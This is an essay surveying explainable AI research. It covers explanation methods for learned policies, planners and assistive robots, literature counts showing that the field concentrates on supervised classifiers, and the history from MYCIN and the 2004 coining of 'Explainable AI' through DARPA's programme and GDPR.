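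Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, try to describe the route to the goal itself. Their agent learns a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. For each state on the agent's best route, a program simulates a few random actions, lets the policy take over again, and counts how often the agent passes through that state on its way to the goal. If the ward has only one door, the robot will return to it almost every time, so the program identifies the door as an essential step. The program then simulates the plan the user has in mind and reports the first essential step that plan would miss.

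Participants rated the resulting reasons for actions highly, but people may like an explanation that has taught them very little. Other researchers have designed stricter tests. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), participants receive an explanation of why one plan would fail and then judge whether a new plan would work. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tests whether people who are not AI experts can identify what caused an agent's mistake.

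A designer can also avoid the problem by making the policy readable, much as Rudin recommends for classifiers. Saulières (2026), in a survey also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and divides them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. He lists 54 works in which the agent learns a readable policy, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, and 34 that fit a readable imitation to an opaque policy. Imitations have the usual weakness of post-hoc models. Milani and colleagues warn that imitations may be unreliable in new situations because they learn only from states in the demonstrations.

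Milani and colleagues also warn about programs that learn to describe an agent's actions from examples of people explaining them. The resulting text can sound convincing even if it has no connection to how the agent chose its actions. A nurse who reads "I turned left to keep patients safe" might trust the robot more without good reason.

### "Broad-XAI" and levels of explanation

Dazeley and colleagues want reinforcement learning to serve as the basis of what they call Broad-XAI. They argue that most research explains only how an input affected an output, which is not enough for machines such as self-driving cars that combine several AI systems. Broad-XAI would merge information from all of these systems into one coherent account of the machine's behaviour, suited to the person asking. It would draw on five levels of explanation, which the delivery robot can illustrate:

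| Level | What it explains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order (reaction) | How the agent responded to its immediate input | The robot stopped because its sensor detected an obstacle |
| First-order (disposition) | The goal or objective behind the behaviour | It is taking medicine to the ward and must not hit anyone |
| Second-order (social) | How predictions about others affected it | It predicted that a porter would push a bed across the junction |
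| Nth-order (cultural) | How it adjusted to what others expect of it | It let a family go first because people expect robots to give way |
| Meta | How the explanation itself came about | It mentioned the porter because the nurse had asked about the stop |

This broad sense mostly adds deeper reasons for what an agent does, whereas the one that Liao and colleagues favour adds information about a model. The failure rate of the robot's obstacle sensor has no obvious place in Dazeley and colleagues' levels, though it would be a standard example of what Liao and colleagues want to include. None of the nine categories in the IBM question bank covers what the robot predicted about the porter.

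Higher-level explanations also carry a greater risk of describing reasoning the agent never did. A policy trained with penalties for collisions might learn to stop at junctions without predicting anything about porters. A second-order explanation would then sound better than a zero-order one but be false. Dazeley and colleagues tie each level to the kind of intentionality the agent used in making the decision, so the social level is appropriate only for agents that actually predict what others will do. Someone would have to check this for each agent before offering such explanations.

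### Perception, failure and movement

Robots raise questions that planners and policies on a screen do not. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, imagine a person who asks a domestic robot for a cold fizzy drink and then sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The person may first need to ask what the robot is doing, since its movements don't make this clear. Users of a classifier seldom have to ask this, because they already know its task. The person may also ask how a drink from the pantry will be cold (the robot will add ice) and why the robot is not using the refrigerator. The robot could answer the last question with a cause, such as a younger brother having drunk the cold one, or a purpose, such as saving the cold one for a later outing.

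A robot may also be wrong about its surroundings. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a version of model reconciliation for a wheelchair with a robotic arm. Suppose the user asks why the arm cannot grasp a greenish cup. A language model matches the user's words to the names in the robot's records, and the program makes four checks:

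1. Is this kind of object in the robot's database?
2. Can the robot in fact perform the action now?
3. Is the object in the robot's record of the current scene?
4. Is the action waiting for a precondition, or has the robot never learned it?

The explanation comes from the first check that accounts for the disagreement. If the cup is missing from the record of the scene, the explanation is that the robot has not detected it. Unlike the 2017 method, this method does not require a complete model of what the user believes.

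The user can then correct the robot. If the explanation is that the microwave is closed and the user replies that it is open, the program changes the record. If the robot has not detected a cup, the program may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) also allows corrections in both directions, on the grounds that neither the person nor the robot is likely to start with a complete model. When the robot was mistaken, the 2017 method would have persuaded the user to accept the mistake. Two-way correction avoids this, although a mistaken user could now introduce an error into the robot's records.

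Fox and colleagues describe a related way to explain failures during a task. Once the planner has made a plan, a program lists the facts that its actions depend on, such as a clear connection between two points. If one of these facts changes, the program alerts the planner, and the changed fact explains why the robot has to replan. Delays are harder to handle, because whether the plan still works depends on how much spare time it has.

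People can also learn a robot's goal from the way it moves. In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished legible motion from predictable motion. Legible motion lets people who don't know the goal work it out quickly, while predictable motion matches what people expect when they already know the goal.

Suppose a robot is approaching two neighbouring doors and is heading for the left one. A simple model of an observer treats a door as less likely to be the goal the further the robot would have gone out of its way to reach it. If that extra distance is e metres, the door's probability is proportional to exp(−e). On a straight path to the left door, the extra distance is 0 metres for that door and perhaps 0.2 metres for the right one, so the observer gives the left door a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 55 percent. If the robot swings further left early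 on, the extra distances might be 0.3 and 1.5 metres, and the probability rises to about 77 percent. The robot's motion alone then makes its destination much clearer, though its path is 0.3 metres longer than necessary.

This would help a nurse walking towards the robot, who may have no time to read an explanation. The robot's path shows which door it is heading for, but it can't show that the corridor behind the other door is closed. Chakraborti and colleagues (2018) contrast legible motion with whole task plans, which they consider harder to make understandable. People can judge a movement by simple rules, such as how close it is to the shortest path, but their expectations about a task are harder to discover.

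### Whether explicit models are easier to explain

Many planning researchers believe they have an advantage over machine learning researchers in making systems explainable. According to the 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, the agenda of the field's workshop describes model-based approaches as "arguably better suited" to explanation than black-box learning.

The best argument for this is that an explanation can use the planner's model directly. Fox and colleagues note that such models usually describe what is possible in the world, not how to search for a plan. The nurse can therefore learn that a corridor is closed without needing to know which algorithm found the detour. Anyone with the two models and an optimal planner can also check that this correction makes the detour the best plan. LIME's explanation of Bob's refusal is approximate and comes with no such guarantee.

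The claim is weaker when it concerns how planners reach their decisions. Fox and colleagues call planners transparent, but they mean transparent to the people who program them. They also concede that well-understood algorithms can produce results that are hard to explain, and give linear programming as an example.

An explicit model also does not guarantee language that people can follow. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) used a language model to adapt explanations of plans for AI experts, specialists in the relevant field, and non-experts. Independent participants then judged which audience each explanation was for. In a construction example, 49.8 percent of their answers were correct, while guessing would give about a third. They recognised 55.0 percent of the explanations meant for construction specialists but only 36.7 percent of those meant for non-experts, probably because technical terms from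 the planner, such as "Pareto optimality", remained in the text. The study tested whether people recognised the intended audience, not whether they understood the plan, but it suggests that rewording alone does not make a planner's concepts familiar.

A more serious limit is that an explicit model covers only what someone has written down. Besch and colleagues' program can report that the green cup is missing from the robot's record of the scene, but not why the vision system failed to detect it. If a trained neural network does the detecting, explaining the miss would take the same narrow techniques that developers use for other classifiers. An explicit model can also be wrong. An explanation drawn from it would then be faithful to the planner but still mislead the nurse, much as the asthma rule accurately described a dangerous model.

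Learned agents can gain part of the same advantage. Sakai and colleagues say that most explanation methods from planning are difficult to apply directly to agents that learn on their own. Their method uses a learned world model to simulate alternatives in a similar way. The model's predictions may be wrong, however, and the method assumes that the user and the agent describe the world with the same set of states. A planner's model usually meets that condition because people wrote it, but a neural network trained on camera images may represent the world in terms that a nurse wouldn't understand.

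So the planning researchers' claim is well supported where a decision follows from a model written in familiar terms, because a program can then check the explanation exactly. There is much less evidence that people understand such explanations better. The 27 participants in the 2018 study saw only corrections to a map, with no explanation of a learned policy on the same task for comparison.

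## How far research concentrates on supervised learning

The claim that explainable AI concentrates on supervised learning combines two claims. The first is that most of the research deals with machine learning rather than hand-built systems such as planners, and the second is that most of the research on machine learning explains supervised models, usually classifiers. These claims need separate evidence. A paper on explaining a delivery robot's planner would count against the first, while a paper on explaining a policy the robot had learned from rewards would count only against the second.

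### Counts by task

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence that research concentrates on supervised learning. Nauta and colleagues searched twelve large computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with title words beginning "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 results and kept 494 after removing workshop papers, tutorials and similar items. Of these, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine-learning model, including 312 that introduced a new method. They then sorted the 312 by the model's task: classification, regression, policy learning or something else.

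About 197 papers, or 63 percent, dealt with classification. The share for supervised learning as a whole is probably higher, because regression, which means predicting a number such as a price, is normally supervised too. The model was a neural network in 75 percent of the papers, and 64 percent of the papers explained single predictions. That last share was 82 percent among the 49 papers that only applied or evaluated existing methods.

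Nauta and colleagues warn that their choice of conferences may have strongly influenced the figures for tasks. Their count also stops in 2020, and no later count by task appears to cover the whole field. More recent reviews of narrower areas show a similar pattern. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), 92 models (88 percent) performed classification, 11 regression and one ranking. Diagnosis is naturally a classification problem, though, so the share may be lower outside medicine. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, found that researchers usually chose a binary classification task. Regression tasks, such as predicting apartment prices, were relatively rare. The survey recommends reinforcement learning as a subject for future experiments.

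A count by task shows which tasks researchers demonstrated their methods on, but the methods may work on others too. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that many methods for classifiers need the continuous score behind the decision, and can therefore also explain regression models. LIME and SHAP explained Bob's score of 0.40 rather than the refusal itself, so they would have worked just as well on a model that predicted how much money he would repay. But this flexibility has limits. The taxonomy lists clustering, regression, classification, and detecting or outlining objects in images as typical tasks, and none of these involves choosing a sequence of actions.

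### Machine-learning conferences since 2023

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin and Vaughan, 2026) is the largest recent analysis of what explainability papers study. It argues that researchers have developed methods before settling what the methods should achieve, based on 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It gives the period as 2023–2024, although its results also include ICLR 2025.

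Moshkovitz and colleagues first searched abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the corresponding nouns. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether each paper claimed to be mainly about the explainability of machine-learning models, and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about those that did. The questions cover what the papers claim, not whether the claims are sound. The researchers repeated the procedure on papers from two 2025 conferences, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing).

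| What the papers claim | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | CVPR | ACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications in computer vision | 46% | 100% | 13% |
| Applications in language processing | 26% | 0% | 77% |
| Mainly about concept-based explanations | 31% | 42% | 25% |
| Mainly about mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 8% | 27% |
| Mainly about feature attribution or saliency maps | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Mainly about data attribution | 3% | 0% | 4% |
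| Mainly about models other than neural networks | 16% | 0% | 0% |

Concept-based explanations describe a model in terms people recognise, for example by showing how much stripes matter to the class "zebra". Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal computations, and data attribution traces outputs back to training examples. The categories overlap. The figures in the first column are simple averages over six conferences, so a small conference counts as much as a large one.

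Some of the other answers are relevant to the paper's main argument. The main contribution of 77 percent of the papers was a new method, while only 11 percent formally defined explainability. Experiments on faithfulness appeared in 56 percent and user studies in 11 percent.

To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 of them (88 percent). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70 to 96 percent. The checks also averaged little more than one for each of the 20 questions, which is too few to show which figures are reliable, so the figures for individual topics are best read as approximate.

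None of these figures directly measures how many papers study supervised models. A computer vision paper may explain an image classifier or a model that generates images, and feature attribution works on learned policies as well as classifiers. About five in six papers study neural networks, but this does not show how those networks were trained. The analysis also provides no evidence that most explainability research concerns machine learning, because the language model selected only papers about machine learning.

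The analysis suggests that the subject has changed since Nauta and colleagues' count. Feature attribution, which scores the importance of individual features, was the most common kind of explanation in their sample but now ranks third, behind two topics that barely appear in older surveys. The share of papers on mechanistic interpretability rose at all three conferences between the two years covered, from 18 to 23 percent at NeurIPS, 8 to 17 percent at ICML and 20 to 30 percent at ICLR. Much of that work examines language models, so 63 percent may no longer be a good estimate of the share of papers that explain classifiers.

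The choice of keywords also affects the results. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve "XAI" for post-hoc methods, but searched for "interpretable" because some papers use that word for post-hoc methods. About half of the papers they found were mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter were mainly about post-hoc explanations of black boxes. A large part of the sample may therefore fall outside their own definition of XAI.

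### What researchers and practitioners use

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed people with direct experience of explainability methods and found that new papers are a poor guide to which methods people use. They received 43 responses and excluded nine from people who had used only interpretable models. Of the remaining 34 respondents, most worked in universities and about 18 percent in industry. When asked about a recent project, 70.6 percent said they had used feature attribution, compared with 29.4 percent for concept-based explanations, 26.5 percent for counterfactuals and 11.8 percent for mechanistic interpretability.

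Feature attribution was far more common in these projects than as the subject of new papers. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because respondents could name several methods, while a paper counted only if attribution was its main subject. But the gap is large, and the respondents' reasons for choosing a method help explain it. About half cited ease of use or good documentation, and nearly as many cited popularity, while 29.4 percent cited rigorous research. The more common reasons favour older methods with ready-made software. Even so, the 24 people who used feature attribution named 16 different methods.

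The respondents mostly wanted to understand patterns in data, increase trust or find faults in models. Only three people (8.8 percent) mentioned complying with regulations. Three quarters said that the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Yet 44.1 percent did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5 percent did not check whether their explanations were correct.

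Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond to the survey. The survey also covered which methods people used, but not what kind of model they were explaining. Its results show that a standard technique of narrow explainable AI remains popular, at least among these 34 people. This is consistent with a concentration on supervised models but does not measure it.

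### Searches that miss planners and robots

Evidence for the first claim, that most of the research concerns machine learning, is weaker because the large counts are mostly based on that assumption. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vilone and Longo (2020) reviewed about 350 papers, more than 200 of which proposed new methods. They began by searching Google Scholar for "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable machine learning" and "interpretable machine learning", so two of their three phrases included machine learning. They took papers from the first ten pages of results, then followed those papers' references. Following references tends to lead to work that the same community already cites.

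Vilone and Longo's taxonomy of methods has a similar bias. It describes the problem that a method addresses as either classification or regression, so it has no category for explaining a planner's route or a robot's policy. They knew of such work, since elsewhere in the review they list what an explanation of a plan should contain, but readers can't use the taxonomy to find out how common that work is.

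Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, built a much larger collection of 5,199 papers up to the end of 2022. It includes papers about explaining AI systems even if they are not labelled XAI, but it began with papers whose titles and abstracts contained at least two of 20 terms. The terms include "feature attribution", "saliency" and "counterfactual explanation", but none is specific to plans, policies or robots. The titles *Explainable Planning* and *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* contain none of the terms, so papers like these could enter only through their abstracts or through later steps that added papers from existing reading lists and citations.

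Jacovi acknowledges a bias towards computer science, influential papers and papers that use the chosen keywords. The analysis counts papers by academic field, such as medicine or law, not by task or type of model. It also shows which computer science papers are cited most by XAI papers in computer science. Eight of the top ten introduced methods for explaining or visualising trained models, with LIME and SHAP in the first two places. The other two are general works on explanation, including Miller's. None of the ten is about planning. This suggests where the field's attention lies, but the keyword list is full of attribution terms, so it will tend to find papers that cite attribution methods.

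Each count leaves out planners in a different way:

| Count | How papers got in | What it can show about planners and policies |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | Title words at twelve conferences; the paper had to explain a machine-learning model | Has a category for learned policies but excludes planners that are not learned |
| Vilone and Longo | Three search phrases, then references | Nothing; the only problem types are classification and regression |
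| Jacovi | Twenty keywords, reading lists and citations | Nothing; it sorts papers by academic field |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Abstract keywords at three machine-learning conferences; the paper had to be about machine-learning models | Nothing; no question concerns the task |

Searches for "explainable" or "interpretable" would also not reliably find work on how robots make themselves understood, which often uses other words, such as "legible" for motion that lets a nurse guess which door a robot is heading for. The same searches miss some of the information that belongs to the broad sense of explainable AI. Nauta and colleagues excluded papers that explained only data and treated fairness as out of scope, so they would not have counted a proposal for datasheets.

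Surveys limited to a narrow subject are even weaker evidence. Burkart and Huber's survey on supervised learning and Belle and Papantonis's survey on models that classify or predict show that there was enough work on these subjects to fill a survey, but not how much there was on others. Liao and Varshney's remark that most XAI work deals with machine learning is more useful because it describes the field and not just their own chapter, but they did not base it on a count.

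Reviews that start from explanation in general cover a more varied literature. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) includes studies of expert systems, strategy games, robotic agents and military training as well as classifiers. References to expert systems and machine learning were the most common. This mixture arises partly because the review includes work from before machine learning became dominant.

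Nauta and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on the first claim. Of the 494 papers left after they removed workshop papers and the like, 361, or 73 percent, were about methods for explaining machine-learning models. Machine learning would have a large majority even if all 133 rejected papers had explained planners or other hand-built systems, and some were rejected for other reasons, such as using "explain" in an unrelated sense. But only two of the twelve conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, cover AI as a whole. The others specialise in areas such as machine learning, computer vision and data mining, and none is devoted to planning or robotics.

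By a similar calculation, the 63 percent for classification would fall below half if the search had missed more than about 80 papers with new methods for explaining something else. That is not many, given that Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explainable reinforcement learning alone, although his survey runs to 2026. But a wider search would also find more papers on classifiers. Jacovi reports exponential growth in XAI papers from medicine, a field largely missing from the conferences that Nauta and colleagues searched. The healthcare review suggests that most of the models in those papers would be classifiers.

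## Why research settled on supervised classifiers

Researchers were explaining AI systems, most of them built by hand, forty years before DARPA launched its programme. The usual reasons given for the later focus on supervised classifiers are that classifiers are technically convenient, that deep learning made models opaque, that decisions about loans and prison matter to people, that the law requires reasons, and that researchers build tools for themselves. Several of these help explain why the field turned to machine learning, but fewer explain why it focused on classifiers within machine learning.

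### From rule traces to simulated soldiers

Researchers at Stanford developed the program MYCIN in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. It used several hundred if-then rules. One of them, slightly simplified, was that if a bacterium came from a normally sterile part of the body and probably entered through the gut, there was some evidence that it was *Bacteroides*. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) recounts that the developers of such systems soon realised that doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith.

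MYCIN's explanations were traces of its rules. The program worked backwards from a possible conclusion, looking for rules that could establish it and asking the doctor for any facts those rules needed. If the doctor answered a question by typing WHY, the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that depended on the first rule's conclusion. Typing HOW listed the rules behind a conclusion it had already reached. These explanations were faithful because the rules it displayed were the ones it used.

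However, a trace could not show why a rule was medically sound. William Swartout worked on this problem in the early 1980s with programs that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in excess. Such a program might reduce the dose when a patient's blood calcium was high, and a trace would report only that. The programmer knew the reason, that calcium and digitalis can both push the heart towards a dangerous rhythm, but the code did not contain it. Swartout wrote down the medical facts and treatment principles separately, had a second program generate the advisory program from them, and kept a record of each step. His system, XPLAIN, could then justify the lower dose by citing the shared effect on the heart.

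In today's terms, MYCIN's traces were explanations in the narrow sense. Swartout's justifications went further by showing where the rules came from, and a datasheet does something similar for a trained model. Part of the broad sense of explainable AI therefore predates the current field.

DARPA said in its 2016 call that hand-built systems lost ground because they cost too much to build and were too brittle for the real world. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, add that the systems' explanations also fell short, because summarising a program's inner workings does not necessarily help anyone understand it. On this account, researchers moved on from these systems because they had failed, leaving the problem of explaining them unsolved.

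Some early work dealt with systems that act. In 1994, the program Debrief let simulated fighter pilots justify their decisions after a mission. Ten years later, van Lent and colleagues described *Full Spectrum Command*, a US Army training game in which the player commands about 120 soldiers. If the player orders a platoon to clear a building, the program assigns one squad to guard the perimeter and the rest to the assault, which it divides into floors, then rooms, then movements for individual soldiers. The soldiers also react to events such as enemy fire, so players could lose track of how their orders had led to the result and might blame the program for their own mistakes. The game therefore let players click on a soldier while replaying the mission and choose a question from a menu. The ideal answer would trace the soldier's behaviour back to the player's order. Such an answer is much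 closer to explaining the delivery robot's detour than to explaining Bob's refusal.

### Who first used the term

Van Lent and colleagues called this feature "Explainable AI (XAI)", and Adadi and Berrada credit them with coining the term in a 2018 survey. Liao and Varshney instead date it to expert systems "half a century ago", which would mean the early 1970s, but they cite no source and give no example.

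The two accounts are probably about different things. The problem of explaining AI goes back to expert systems, and so does the adjective "explainable". Swartout, Paris and Moore published an article in 1991 with "Design for explainable expert systems" in its title, and van Lent and colleagues name that project as a forerunner. But their 2004 paper is the earliest of these works to use the phrase "explainable AI" with its abbreviation. They don't say that the name is new, so someone may have used it earlier.

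For some years the term "explainable AI" was used mostly in military simulation. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, Lane, Core and colleagues used it for a tool from the same institute that let simulated entities answer questions about their activities, which they were connecting to an automated tutor. DARPA's call lists the 2004 paper among earlier work, so its programme may have taken the name from there. Gunning and Aha say they preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because the programme aimed to make systems understandable through effective explanations and drew on the psychology of explanation.

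The people who first called their work XAI were explaining hand-built agents that carried out orders over time, so the term was not originally limited to explaining classifiers.

### The two problems DARPA set

The call for DARPA's programme set two areas of test problems from the start: classifying events of interest in multimedia data, and learning decision policies for a simulated autonomous system. DARPA chose them to represent two approaches to machine learning, classification and reinforcement learning, and two military needs, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. Later surveys sometimes describe the programme as having begun with classification, but the call does not support this. Because the call covered both areas, the programme is not an obvious cause of the field's concentration on classifiers.

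The call put supervised learning at the centre of the first area. It mentioned unsupervised techniques, which look for patterns in data that isn't labelled with correct answers, only as a possible way of organising the data for an explanation. In the second area, it allowed explanations to cover any planning modules that came with the learned policy, so a planner could enter the programme only as part of a learning agent.

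The day after it published the call, DARPA told prospective bidders to expect about 8 to 12 development teams, each costing $800,000 to $2 million a year. It chose eleven. A DARPA update from November 2017 lists the problems each one took on:

| Problem | Teams | Some of their planned tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both | UC Berkeley, Charles River Analytics, UCLA | Questions about images; pedestrian detection; *Minecraft*; the behaviour of a humanoid robot |
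| Decision policies only | Oregon State, PARC, Carnegie Mellon | Strategy games; a simulated drone; mobile service robots |
| Data analysis only | SRI International, Raytheon BBN, UT Dallas, Texas A&M, Rutgers | Questions about images and films; recognising activities in cooking videos |

Eight teams worked on data analysis and six on decision policies, including three that worked on both. This split slightly favours supervised learning, though it doesn't reflect how much money each team received or how it divided its time. If the wider field had followed DARPA's example, papers on learned policies would be nearly as common as papers on classifiers.

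DARPA is also unlikely to be the origin, because Ribeiro and colleagues had introduced LIME before DARPA's call, which cites it as an example of a promising approach. The programme did restrict its funding to machine learning, so it is a documented cause of some of the work on trained models, but at most a minor cause of the preference for classifiers.

The teams working on policies may also have had the harder job. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a report on one team's experience in the programme, calls it impossible to understand directly how a reasonably complex agent with a deep network turns observations into actions. The same is true of a large image classifier, but the report also lists a lesson specific to reinforcement learning, that many agents that seem to perform well are extremely brittle and do not lend themselves to explanation. If an agent has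 learned a trick that fails as soon as its surroundings change slightly, there may be no sensible strategy to describe.

### What makes classifiers convenient

The bank's classifier is a fixed function that takes in one application, returns one score, and does not affect what the next application contains. Each of these features makes an explanation easier to compute, but they do not all favour classifiers over the same alternatives.

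LIME and Shapley values depend on querying the same function many times. A classifier stays the same between queries and returns its output quickly, as does a learned policy once training is over. A planner can also be treated as a function from a planning problem to a plan, but every query requires a new search. The need for many fast queries therefore favours trained models over planners, but it doesn't favour classifiers over policies.

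A single output matters because attribution works by dividing a number, such as the gap between Bob's score and the average applicant's. A plan with ten steps has no equally obvious number to divide. A program could divide the plan's total cost, but the nurse still wouldn't know why the robot stopped at reception. In this respect too, a policy is more like a classifier than a plan is, because it gives one action at a time.

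Unlike a policy, whose actions affect what it observes next, a classifier makes each decision independently. Comparing 5,000 altered inputs therefore takes 5,000 queries to a classifier. With a policy, following each altered situation for another 100 steps would take 500,000 queries and an accurate simulator. Researchers can avoid these extra queries and the simulator only by explaining the immediate action alone, as a saliency map does.

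Explaining other systems takes extra work, which is a good reason to expect more papers on classifiers. But this may not be why researchers preferred them, since nobody seems to have asked researchers how they chose which systems to explain.

Public datasets seem to explain only part of the focus on classifiers, because researchers working on policies also had public resources by 2016. DARPA pointed bidders on the classification problem to data from NIST, the data-mining conference KDD and the competition site Kaggle. It pointed those working on policies to simulators, including OpenAI Gym, a free collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. But datasets had been available for much longer, since the best-known public repository for machine learning dates from 1987 and Gym from April 2016. They are also easier to use, because a researcher can download one and train a classifier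 the same day. This advantage in time and effort would have mattered most in the years when LIME and SHAP became standard.

The flexibility of methods such as LIME explains their popularity better than it explains why research centres on classifiers. DARPA wanted to support methods that treat a model as a black box because they "could apply to almost any machine learning application". This flexibility probably helped them spread, and about half of the practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed said they had chosen a method for its ease of use or documentation. But a method that works on almost any model gives researchers no reason to focus on classifiers in particular.

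### Clustering, where no label is correct

None of these conveniences depends on supervision. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search never use the record of who repaid, so similar methods should also work on a model trained without correct answers.

Clustering provides a test. Suppose a bank wants to sort its customers into k groups of similar people, with no record of which group anyone belongs in. The most common method, k-means, chooses k points called centres, μ₁ to μ_k, and assigns each customer x to the nearest one. It tries to minimise

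cost = Σ min_j ‖x − μ_j‖²

which is the sum of the squared distances between customers and their centres. The result can be hard to explain because the distance combines every feature at once. "You are closer to centre 3 than to centre 5" does not tell a customer much.

Dasgupta, Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, proposed describing the groups with a small decision tree. Their algorithm works as follows:

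1. Run k-means, and label each customer with the nearest centre.
2. Find a feature and a threshold that put at least two centres on different sides and separate as few customers as possible from their own centres. Each customer so separated is a mistake.
3. Set the mistakes aside and repeat the step on each side, until every branch contains a single centre.

The finished tree has k leaves, one for each group, so a description of any group needs at most k − 1 thresholds.

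Suppose a bank groups eight customers by their savings and debts there, in thousands of dollars. Four do little business with the bank: (0, 0), (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Four do a lot: (7, 7), (7, 7), (3, 7) and (7, 3). With k = 2, k-means finds these two groups, with centres at (1, 1) and (6, 6), and the squared distances from customers to their centres add up to 48. No single threshold reproduces the groups, because one customer in the first group has more savings than one in the second, and the same is true of debts. The tree must therefore misplace at least one customer. If it splits the customers at savings of $5,000, the person with $3,000 in savings and $7,000 in debts moves to the first group. After the centres are recalculated, the sum of squared distances is 66.7, which is 39 percent higher, but the bank can now describe the first group as "customers with savings of no more than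 $5,000".

Dasgupta and colleagues proved a limit on how much this simplicity can worsen a clustering. For k groups, their tree's error is at most a constant multiple of k² times that of the best possible clustering, regardless of the number of customers or features. For two groups, a single threshold always comes within a constant factor of the best clustering. They also showed that on some datasets, any tree of this kind has an error at least about log k times the minimum. Gamlath, Jia, Polak and Svensson (2021) later narrowed the gap for k-means with an algorithm whose worst-case ratio grows as k log² k, and found datasets on which no tree can do better than a ratio proportional to k.

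The method turns clustering into classification. It first generates labels for the unlabelled data, then fits a readable classifier to them. This supports the idea that having a fixed function with one output per input makes a system convenient to explain, and counts against the idea that researchers needed correct labels.

However, Dasgupta and colleagues showed that standard algorithms for growing decision trees, given the same labels, can produce arbitrarily bad clusterings. These algorithms are designed to get the labels right, but even a few wrong labels can make a clustering much worse if the customers concerned are far from their new centre. Researchers therefore had to design an algorithm specifically for clustering. The tree also shows customers where the boundaries are, but not why the bank should use two groups instead of five or whether the groups correspond to anything real,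 questions that have no counterpart for a loan classifier.

Clustering is easy enough to explain that technical difficulty cannot be the reason so little of the literature deals with it. A more likely reason is that people seldom demand an explanation for a cluster. Bob is directly affected when a bank refuses him a loan, but being placed in group 3 may not affect him in any way he would notice.

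### Deep learning after 2012

In 2012, a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and such networks spread quickly through AI research. They were far harder to follow than the rules in MYCIN. DARPA, the largest funder, wrote that it would focus on machine learning because the "most critical and most opaque components" of AI systems were based on it.

Opacity is not limited to classifiers. DARPA's list of opaque techniques includes reinforcement learning, and its slides for bidders illustrated the need for explanation with IBM's question-answering system Watson and with AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go partly by trial and reward. Opacity can therefore explain why researchers concentrated on trained models and neglected planners, but not why they preferred classifiers to the policies that reinforcement learning produces. Timing may explain that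 preference. The networks that became famous in 2012 were image classifiers, so these were the opaque models most researchers had available when they began looking for ways to explain them.

DARPA also assumed that the best-performing models tend to be the least explainable. It illustrated this with a graph that plots no measurements, which Gunning and Aha call "notional". Rudin rejects the assumption for tabular data with meaningful features. If she is right, researchers put more effort into post-hoc methods than they needed to. Putting in less would not have changed the subject of the research much, because the readable models she prefers for predicting credit risk and rearrest are also supervised classifiers.

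### Consequential decisions and the law

Many of the decisions that people most want explained are classifications. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review written for DARPA's programme, describes four obstacles identified by the computer scientist Ed Felten. An algorithm may be a trade secret, it may be too complex for a layperson, it may use information in a way that is rational but unreasonable, or people may want to know how its results can be consistent with a legal or moral code. According to the review, secrecy has led to unfairness in loans, hiring, insurance and release from prison, where a program typically places each person in one of a few categories.

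The high stakes of decisions about credit and criminal justice clearly influenced which examples researchers used. Rudin built her argument around rearrest and credit, and Arya and colleagues used a bank as their example. The evidence that these stakes determined the overall balance of research is much weaker. Nearly half of the recent machine-learning papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed claimed applications in computer vision, whereas data on loans and criminal records normally comes in tables. DARPA's motives were military. A wrong decision by a self-driving car can be as serious as a refused loan, so the stakes alone would not have led researchers to classifiers.

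Legal pressure has a better-documented but limited effect. It was a cause of research on counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and colleagues proposed partly to give people useful information under the GDPR. They put the regulation in the subtitle of their paper.

For the rest of the field, the dates fit poorly:

- American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, yet no comparable field of research grew up around the requirement.
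- LIME appeared in February 2016. The EU adopted the GDPR that April, and the regulation did not apply until May 2018. Drafts had been public since 2012, so researchers could have anticipated it, but Ribeiro and colleagues based their case on whether people should trust a model.
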